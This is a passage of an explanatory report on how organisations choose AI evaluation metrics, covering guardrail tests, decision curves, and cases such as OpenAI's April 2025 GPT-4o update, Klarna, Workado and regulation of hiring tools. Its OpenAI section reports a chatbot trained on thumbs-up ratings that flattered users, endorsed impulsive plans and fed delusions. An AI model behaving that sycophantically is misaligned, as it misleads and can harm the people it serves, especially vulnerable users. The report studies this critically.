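Although Spotify has hundreds of millions of users, only about 64% of its experiments yield enough valid information for a decision, according to the company's *Beyond Winning*. A neutral result counts towards that figure only if the experiment was large enough to detect an effect. Otherwise, Spotify classes it as "unpowered" (InfoQ, 2025).

More guardrails make a good change more likely to fail by bad luck. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or under 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore design each test to be more sensitive. With ten guardrails and a success metric, each test needs about a 98% chance of passing a good change to keep the overall chance at 80%, which takes more than twice as many users. A team without enough users has to drop guardrails,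 widen margins or accept that it will reject many good changes.

#### What teams do when a guardrail fails

Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, credits guardrails with catching regressions in 42% of the company's experiments. The article, which promotes testing software that Spotify sells, includes in that figure changes that only failed to improve their target, so guardrails probably stopped a smaller share. Rydberg advises choosing guardrails before seeing the results, because a team that waits will explain away every regression.

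He describes a failed guardrail as a reason to investigate and leaves the decision to people. Airbnb also left the decision to people. Its guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them after review (InfoQ, 2021). This discretion is useful when a metric is a poor proxy, but it also lets a team under pressure override a correct warning.

A guardrail is also relative to the current version, unlike the office's absolute floors for systems A, B and C. If each of ten releases raises the rate of harmful answers by just under 0.1 percentage points, all ten can pass while the rate climbs from 0.1% to nearly 1.1%. An organisation can prevent this drift by adding an absolute ceiling or by comparing each release with a fixed earlier version.

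### Finding the weights

Few people can say offhand how many correct answers are worth one harmful answer. In metric elicitation, people choose between systems instead, and analysts infer the weight of each metric from those choices. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) gives methods that need few comparisons and still work when some choices are inconsistent.

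An official at the benefits office might face three choices:

1. 90% accuracy with 0.5% harmful answers, or 88% with 0.3%. The safer system gives up 20 correct answers per 1,000 to avoid two harmful ones. If she picks it, she values avoiding a harmful answer at more than 10 correct ones.
2. 90% with 0.5%, or 87% with 0.4%. The safer system now gives up 30 correct answers to avoid one harmful one. If she declines it, her figure is below 30.
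3. 90% with 0.5%, or 86% with 0.3%. This tests a figure of 20. If she picks the safer system, her figure is between 20 and 30.

She can stop there. Considering only accuracy and harmful answers, C beats A if a harmful answer counts for more than 14 correct ones, and beats B if it counts for just over 13 or more. C also has a better impact ratio, which increases its lead.

*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the approach to fairness. Its method infers how much people mind each kind of error and each gap between groups, and how they trade the two off. These methods assume that preferences follow a formula of a known type. An official who rejects any system with more than 0.5% harmful answers is applying a fixed limit, and a method that fits constant weights will misdescribe her preferences. The results also depend on whom the organisation asks, which a later section discusses.

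#### Decision curves in medicine

Doctors disagree about how to weigh errors, and decision-curve analysis is a way of comparing models without first settling the disagreement. It uses the cost rule from the first section in reverse. A doctor who would order a biopsy for any patient with at least a 10% risk of cancer in effect treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a model at a threshold *t* is then

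net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the last term to an exchange rate, which converts unnecessary biopsies into the same unit as cancers found.

In a hypothetical example, 10% of men have high-grade prostate cancer, and a test detects 40% of the cancers with a false positive rate of 10%. Among 1,000 men, it finds 40 cancers and causes 90 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary biopsies offset one cancer found, so the 90 biopsies offset 10 cancers and the net benefit is 30 per 1,000. Giving everyone a biopsy finds all 100 cancers but causes 900 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 5%, which suits a doctor more worried about missing cancer,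 19 unnecessary biopsies offset one cancer found, so the net benefit is about 35 for the test and about 53 for giving everyone a biopsy.

A decision curve plots these results over the range of reasonable thresholds. If one model is best throughout, doctors can agree to use it even if they disagree about the weights. The range can be wide. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes discussions with clinicians in several countries about when a suspected ovarian cancer justifies advanced surgery. Their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, which means accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer treated.

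The benefits office could do the same with its exchange rate. If everyone it consults thinks avoiding one harmful answer is worth at least 15 correct ones, C wins and they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If their figures run from 5 to 25, the choice depends on which figure is used, so the office has to resolve the disagreement. It should set the range before it sees the results, so that it can't pick one that favours the system it already prefers.

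#### Learning from past experiments

Companies with many past experiments can also use them to compare decision rules. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) replayed 123 A/B tests at Netflix to estimate how much each rule would have improved the company's main business metric. A version that wins a test is often partly lucky, so its measured gain tends to be too high. To correct for this, they chose each winner using data from some users and measured its effect on the rest. They estimated that a new rule would raise total gains by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

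*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), also from Netflix, uses past experiments to set weights. The decision depends on a weighted average of the main metric, which is slow to show an effect, and a more sensitive proxy. Even when the goal stays the same, the main metric should get more weight in larger tests, where it is less noisy, and less weight when the proxy tracks it closely.

Both methods take the goal as given. If the goal is retention or revenue, a guardrail that prevents a rare harm will appear to have only drawbacks unless the harm also reduces retention. An organisation that wants to estimate from past results how much safety is worth must first include safety in its measure of success.

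#### Evidence for weights in patient safety

In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a weighted safety score needs evidence for its weights as well as its measurements. They built an example system in which one language model assesses a patient's risks before an anaesthetic, others play specialists such as cardiologists, and another scores how well the assessments agree. The score gives 30% to coverage of the specialist's risks, 30% to critical items, 20% to correctness and specificity, and 10% each to the recommended actions and the order of the risks.

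Suppose the assessment misses one critical risk out of ten and is otherwise perfect. Coverage falls to 0.9, and a rule caps the critical-items score at 0.4. The weighted total is still 79 out of 100, which the system grades as "medium" agreement. Another rule therefore caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person, so that high scores on other metrics don't hide a dangerous omission.

The cap works only if the system detects the omission. A patient who once had the chemotherapy drug bleomycin can suffer fatal lung damage from the high oxygen levels used in anaesthesia. If both the anaesthetist's model and the specialist's omit this risk, they match perfectly and the score is high. Precise wording about the risks they do include would raise it further. Clegg and colleagues therefore want developers to explain why each weight has its value and to show that no score on one metric can hide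 a danger that another should reveal. They report no error rates, so their case rests on how such scores work, not on measured harm to patients.

### Weights or floors

The best argument for weights is that they count every improvement and every loss. A system with 99% accuracy, an impact ratio of 0.79 and no harmful answers would fail the office's floor and lose to B, which is worse on two metrics and only slightly better on the third. C gives a quarter as many harmful answers as B, but under the floor this doesn't count in C's favour. Weights avoid both results, and they make the exchange rate between metrics explicit, so people can challenge it.

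But gains elsewhere may not make up for some losses. Thirty better answers about office opening times don't compensate the claimant who was told to stop taking her medicine, since the benefit goes to other people. Choosing weights also requires more agreement than many organisations can reach. Schultzberg and colleagues note that designing a single combined metric takes long research and strong alignment, that a large company may be too diverse to use one, and that experimenters may struggle to understand the result.

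Floors suit those cases because staff can state them in a sentence, commit to them before seeing any results and check them without a spreadsheet. Adding a useless fourth system to the comparison cannot change which of the others pass. Floors are also the natural way to express a legal minimum.

The objection to a floor is that it contains a weight nobody has examined. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a reasonable-sounding demand for "at least 90% sensitivity" (recall) in cancer detection, which can require very different thresholds depending on how common the cancer is and how good the model is. The floor fixes the benefit without limiting the losses on other metrics. Those losses varied widely among the Arabic-capable models in an earlier section when they had to refuse more harmful prompts. For fairness, *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues,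 2025) finds "limited consensus" on how large a gap between groups to tolerate. It uses a test of statistical significance instead, but that makes the verdict depend partly on how many answers the team collects.

Floors are also unreliable when data are scarce. If B's 0.4% comes from four harmful answers in 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 1.0%. Even C, with one in 1,000, could have a true rate of 0.56%, above the 0.5% limit. An office that requires proof of compliance would have to reject all three systems until it had tested them further.

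The two approaches work better together than alone. The office can keep floors for the few results it would never accept, set them with a margin for chance, and use an explicit exchange rate to choose among the systems that pass. Here the floors rule out system A. Officials can then debate in plain terms whether 40 more correct answers in every 1,000 are worth three more harmful ones and a less equal spread of fraud checks.

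## Documented cases in which business convenience chose the metric

Some organisations choose whichever metric is cheapest to collect, supports the planned release date or looks best in an advertisement. Few record this as their reason, so outsiders have to piece it together from admissions, legal filings and leaks.

### What counts as proof

A choice of metric can fairly be attributed to business convenience only if the people who relied on the metric had some warning that it was missing something, or could easily have checked, and still used the number that suited the business. Otherwise, a metric that turns out badly may have been an honest mistake by people who had no reason to doubt it and no better metric available. Choosing for convenience doesn't require bad faith, since a team close to a deadline can sincerely believe a good result.

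The best evidence is a company's own admission, because a company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it. But the company decides how much to admit, and it will admit a mistake more readily than a motive. Employees who talk to reporters can fill some of the gaps because they were present, but many speak anonymously, so readers cannot tell who has a grievance.

Regulators' allegations prove less than they seem to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the US, issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. If the company settles, no court tests the evidence. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges everything except the company's own public statements "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims made without first-hand knowledge.

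Outsiders who infer a company's motive from its published scores have the hardest task. Even excellent statistical analysis can't show whether the company chose a misleading score cynically or carelessly, because the score looks the same either way.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when this was bad for them. It told one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential, and it encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

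#### What OpenAI has admitted

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, traces the sycophancy to training. OpenAI has a model write replies to prompts, rates them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

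An invented example shows how that can happen. A user shares a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66 if thumbs have 20% of the weight, but the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64 if they have 40%. The flattering reply starts to win once the weight passes about 29%, even though nobody intended to build a model that flatters users.

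OpenAI then put the model through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which use prepared questions, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- A/B tests on a small number of users measured thumbs, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. They suggested that people liked the model.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off.

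None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI therefore could not use a guardrail metric of the kind described in the previous section. Managers had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. They released it because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision OpenAI now describes as "the wrong call".

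Thumbs ratings were also used both to train the model and as a measure in the A/B test. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn them in a test whether or not its advice is good, so the A/B result was weak evidence that the training had improved the model.

#### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update and A/B tested the handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the tests. Users preferred its replies and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

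OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among its A/B metrics but does not mention daily returns. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and that some colleagues could not see why usage mattered. The reporters write that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

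OpenAI and some of its employees differ on how clearly testers warned about sycophancy. The company says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Managers can overrule a vague unease about tone in good faith, but it is much harder to excuse overruling a specific warning about a fault that the company's own rules tell its models to avoid.

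#### Convenience or error?

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, published within days, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) attributes OpenAI's release to error. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check beforehand. He says nearly all the measurable ones looked good, and that AI researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feeling. He also reports that people who train models' behaviour at several companies told him user retention was nowhere near their concerns.

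That is useful evidence about the people who train models, but product managers help decide which version to release, and Turley's team did track retention. Lambert also wrote this six months before the New York Times published the employees' accounts.

*Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article excerpted on ziyunli's personal site, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the model was popular, so engineers kept using the method in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

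Testing for sycophancy was also feasible. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rival company Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy.

The release therefore counts as convenience in the sense used here, because managers had a warning they could have checked and went with the numbers that supported a launch. The evidence that anyone knowingly put growth ahead of users' welfare is much weaker. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions within days to limit the damage, then withdrew the version that its A/B testers had liked best.

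OpenAI's choice of replacement is harder to explain as a mistake. It went back to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI knowingly accepted the fault in return for better results on other metrics, which may have been a reasonable trade for most users.

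#### What changed afterwards

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy or testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an early testing phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

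Outsiders could not confirm most of this. In a July 2025 Georgetown Law brief, four former chief technologists at US government agencies noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent checks. They also asked who had approved the April update and what scores a version needed for release.

Changes to the product are easier to verify. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents whose children show signs of planning to harm themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would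 retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Some of these users were devoted to it and disliked the newer model's guardrails.

Daily use remained a target, however. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

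OpenAI already had reason to doubt that daily use measures benefit. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may drive heavy use as well as result from it, so the study does not show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes. But a target of 5% more daily users doesn't distinguish between people who are being helped and people who are being harmed.

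A/B tests can also miss harm to users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If the chatbot fed their delusions and they returned every day, a test that measured return visits would count them as satisfied.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The HH version probably explains few of these cases, because it was available for only a few days, while GG and other versions were in use for much longer.

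In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI over features that included the chatbot's agreeable tone, its memory and its methods of keeping users engaged. A subpoena is only a request for documents, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* notes. Eight states sued that October, alleging that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in order to win users' trust, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry, and it had introduced a version for teenagers in August. OpenAI admits to the sycophancy but describes it as unintended, so the states would have to prove that it was deliberate.

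### Klarna and the cost of customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, deployed a customer service assistant based on OpenAI's models in early 2024 and announced results a month later. According to the announcement, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*, the assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff, and would add an estimated $40 million to that year's profit. As measures of quality, Klarna reported that customer satisfaction matched that of human agents, repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.

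Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said in a May 2025 Bloomberg interview that cost seemed to have been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025)). That September, on the eve of the company's stock market listing, he said that it had "probably over indexed" on cutting costs with AI (Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025)).

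This admission comes from the person in charge, but it is narrower than headlines suggested. In the May interview he was discussing customer service as a whole, including a few thousand human agents whom Klarna employs through other companies. Some of the lower quality may have come from that outsourcing. He also named a metric that Klarna had given too much weight, but none that it had ignored.

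Klarna's quality figures do not obviously fit his account. HCAMag's *Klarna 'course-correct' after aggressive AI adoption* quotes the company as saying, also in May 2025, that the cost per customer service transaction had fallen 40% since early 2023 while satisfaction held steady. If service got worse, the satisfaction scores did not reflect it.

This can happen when chatbots and people handle different work. In an invented example, customers rate human agents 4.6 out of 5 for simple enquiries and 3.8 for disputes, and the agents handle equal numbers of each, so their average is 4.2. A chatbot that handles only simple enquiries and scores 4.2 is "on par" with them, even though customers rate it 0.4 points lower for the same work. A deployer can avoid this by randomly assigning similar enquiries to the chatbot or to staff and comparing the results, including how many customers had to come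 back.

Klarna kept the savings, and its customers bore any loss of quality. The company then promised that customers could always reach a person and began a pilot with two remote agents of its own. By September it had more than two dozen vacancies. Klarna continued to use AI, and Siemiatkowski still expected staff numbers to fall from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year, mainly because the company would not replace people who left.

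### Workado's 98.3% accuracy

Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI system had written a piece of text. It advertised an accuracy of 98.3% and for a time charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Workado had not made or trained the model behind the tool, so the case is relevant to any company that builds on somebody else's model. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and then made it freely available.

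The students also published their test results. The 98.3% came from tests on academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text. The same public material included the results for non-academic text.

| Published result | What it measures | Type of text |
|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | Accuracy | Academic |
| 74.5% (best result) | Accuracy | Non-academic |
| 53.2% | Recall, the share of AI-written text that the model caught | Non-academic |

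The FTC alleges that Workado relied only on the first figure and did not do its own testing on the kind of text its customers used. It also alleges that Workado advertised the detector as trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, when the students had trained it only on research abstracts.

The FTC was careless with metrics too. When it announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general content and said that the product did no better than a coin toss. That figure, 53.2% before rounding, was the tool's recall, and its accuracy was 74.5%. If both figures came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI-written text, which the complaint does not establish, the tool correctly recognised about 96% of human writing, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The FTC had no need to exaggerate, because even the tool's best result of 74.5% was far below the claimed 98.3%.

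Recall also does not measure false positives, such as a student wrongly accused of cheating, which is one of the harms the FTC itself emphasises. On the same assumption about the test, the false positive rate would be about 4%. In a batch of 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, the tool would catch 53 and wrongly flag about 38 honest students, so around four in ten accusations would be false. A school choosing a detector would need that proportion more than any of the three figures in the table.

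The FTC's *Decision and Order* records that Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The complaint covers claims that are false, misleading or merely unsubstantiated, so the FTC did not have to show that anyone at the company knowingly left out the lower figures. Careless reading is possible, but checking would have taken almost no effort, and the company earned subscriptions from the higher number.

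The FTC finalised the order in August 2025. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence and notify eligible customers. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that the company must describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This requirement could help buyers more than a ban on false figures, because buyers can see what kind of text the company tested.

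### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a generative AI product that drafts summaries of patients' records. It advertised rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which are the same rate. In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports his office's allegation that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

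Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate correctly, and said the press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement carried no financial penalty, and the office's "likely" is well short of a finding, so the case shows that a regulator doubted the figure but not that it was wrong.

Even so, a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to prove. Reviewers would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries, and find no severe errors, to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A company could get a number far more cheaply by counting the errors that busy clinicians happen to notice and report, but that would leave out every error they missed.

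The words "critical" and "severe" matter as much as the number. Pieces said that the industry lacked a way of classifying hallucinations by risk and that it was developing one. Without a shared definition, a hospital could not compare Pieces's rate with a competitor's, and a seller that defines severity narrowly will look safer. A more informative report would give the rate of all hallucinations, the rate at each level of severity, the number of summaries checked and who checked them.

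Pieces stood to gain from reporting a low error rate because hospitals would be more willing to buy, while patients would bear most of the harm from an undetected error. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. The settlement requires the company to explain more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers how to use the products and how the products could cause harm.

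### Selective leaderboard scores

LMArena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes between two anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper led by Cohere Labs, examines how companies may exploit a lack of transparency at LMArena to raise their scores. Cohere builds competing models, so it has an interest in the matter. Lambert notes that LMArena published several responses to clarify its position.

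A company could inflate its score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose it enters ten equally good versions, and chance moves each version's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 15 points above the versions' true level. Publishing only that score would report a real result, but one that is almost certainly too high. A rival that enters one version gets no such advantage.

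Selection of this kind doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. Companies have good reason to test many versions, and the winner may be better than the others. A fair score would come from new votes, collected after the company has committed to a version. But even a fair leaderboard score would show a deployer only which replies people prefer at first sight, as OpenAI's A/B tests did when testers preferred HH.

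### What the cases have in common

Most of the misleading numbers were probably genuine. Users did press thumbs-up, the Norwegian students did measure 98.3% on academic text, and Klarna's costs did fall. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the problems, because the mistake was treating each number as evidence of something else. It helps to ask what the number would look like if the product were failing, since a chatbot that flatters people would still get a high thumbs-up count.

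The convenient metric also tended to be already available. ChatGPT's users generate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits by using it, any company knows what it spends on customer service, and Workado could copy its figure from a web page. By contrast, someone has to build a sycophancy test or pay people to check medical summaries. As a result, managers may never consciously reject the better metric, because when they decide, they have numbers supporting one option and only a few people's unease as a reason against it.

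The people in charge may not always have known better. By their own account, OpenAI's staff had a specific warning before the release. Siemiatkowski's interviews suggest that he recognised the problem at Klarna only after the event. For Workado and Pieces, there is little public evidence of what anyone inside believed.

### Which cases become public

These cases are a poor sample because they overrepresent failures that are easy to notice. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to hundreds of millions of people, who could post screenshots within hours. If a benefits office's chatbot became slightly more agreeable and slightly less accurate, the change would probably attract no attention, because few claimants could compare it with the previous version.

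Regulators also find some kinds of case more easily than others. They can check an advertised accuracy figure against the evidence, but they are less likely to see a flattering metric that a company uses only in its own meetings. Their cases will therefore tend to involve sellers who advertise exaggerated figures, even if buyers and internal teams rely on flattering metrics just as often.

Companies admit to choosing a metric for business convenience when the admission does them little harm or some good. OpenAI published its explanation after it had withdrawn the update. Siemiatkowski promised better service when he made his admission, shortly before Klarna sold shares to investors who, he said, wanted growth rather than savings. Admissions can also be used against a company. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's overly supportive replies.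 Lawyers at other companies have probably noticed, and future explanations may be shorter as a result.

The largest gap in this record is the cases that turned out well. Many organisations must have relied on a convenient metric that worked perfectly well, and others must have delayed a product because a tester was uneasy, but neither makes news. If the Model Behavior team had persuaded OpenAI to hold back HH, hardly anyone outside the company would know about it. A handful of documented failures therefore can't show how often convenient metrics go wrong.

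## What laws and standards require organisations to measure

Laws differ in how much freedom they give organisations to pick a convenient metric. New York City prescribes a formula for hiring tools. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to choose suitable metrics and justify their choice. The US federal regulator of consumer lending decided in 2026 that credit law does not forbid unintended disparities between groups, which removed one of lenders' main reasons for measuring them.

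### New York City's impact ratio

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers automated tools that score or select candidates for jobs and promotions, whether the tools use language models or older methods. Employers that use these tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

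Under the city's rules, if a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from the selection rates. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, for example, the impact ratio for women is 0.80 (24 divided by 30). The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, the kind of check Amsterdam's critics wanted for migrant women. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

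Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. This can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

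Several employers can also share an audit based on their pooled data, so the overall ratio may be good even when the ratio at a particular company is poor.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to measure a tool's accuracy. A tool that picked candidates at random would have impact ratios close to 1, provided there were enough candidates. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. It allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a claim under another law.

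#### Where the four-fifths convention comes from

People often judge impact ratios against 0.80, a convention much older than the city's law. Federal guidelines of 1978 said enforcement agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005) traces the figure to a California advisory committee in the early 1970s. Some members wanted 70% and others 90%, so the committee settled on 80%. It used a simple ratio because the officials applying it could not be expected to run statistical tests.

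A ratio alone does not account for sample size. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If another hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, even though chance is not a credible explanation for the gap. The 1978 guidelines allow for both situations, but the four-fifths rule alone does not.

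The result also depends on which outcome the organisation counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which is close to parity, but the lender rejects the second group five times as often as the first.

The convention is now used well beyond American hiring. DWP's range of 0.80 to 1.25 has the same cut-off, because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80. Upstart and its monitor argued over alternatives using thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90. The history of the 0.80 threshold gives no reason to think that a ratio of 0.81 is harmless.

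#### How few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used tools the law covers. The rules also cover a tool only if its output counts for more than any other factor or can override a human decision. An employer that considers its recruiters to be in charge can therefore decide that it is exempt, and outsiders cannot check.

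The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. DCI Consulting reports that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

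This outcome is unsurprising given the incentives. If an employer with a poor ratio obeys the law, it publishes evidence that candidates can use against it, whereas if it doesn't publish, it risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Fines can build up daily, but only if someone notices the violation.

### The EU's duty to choose and justify

The AI Act's main measurement duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and decisions about essential public benefits, so a tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably count. Most of the duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider.

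| Provision | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Article 9(8) | Test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose |
| Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them |
| Article 13(3)(b) | Tell deployers how accurate the system is, by which metrics and, when appropriate, how it performs for specific groups |
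| Article 15(1) and (3) | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Document the metrics for accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, explain why the performance metrics are appropriate, and record trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements |

None of these provisions names a metric or sets a minimum score. A developer of a fraud model could report recall, precision or another metric, and could compare groups on any of the conflicting fairness measures. Amsterdam could have chosen the false discovery rate, the only published measure on which Smart Check did not disadvantage non-Dutch applicants.

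It would still have had to defend that choice in writing. Annex IV calls for the kind of record missing from the cases in the previous section. Article 9(8) also makes it harder to run the tests first and then pick the most flattering result.

Few people will see the record. Developers assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems outside biometrics. Regulators can demand the technical documentation, and deployers receive the instructions for use, but a rejected applicant has no right to either. A weak justification may therefore go unchallenged until something goes wrong.

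#### When the duties begin

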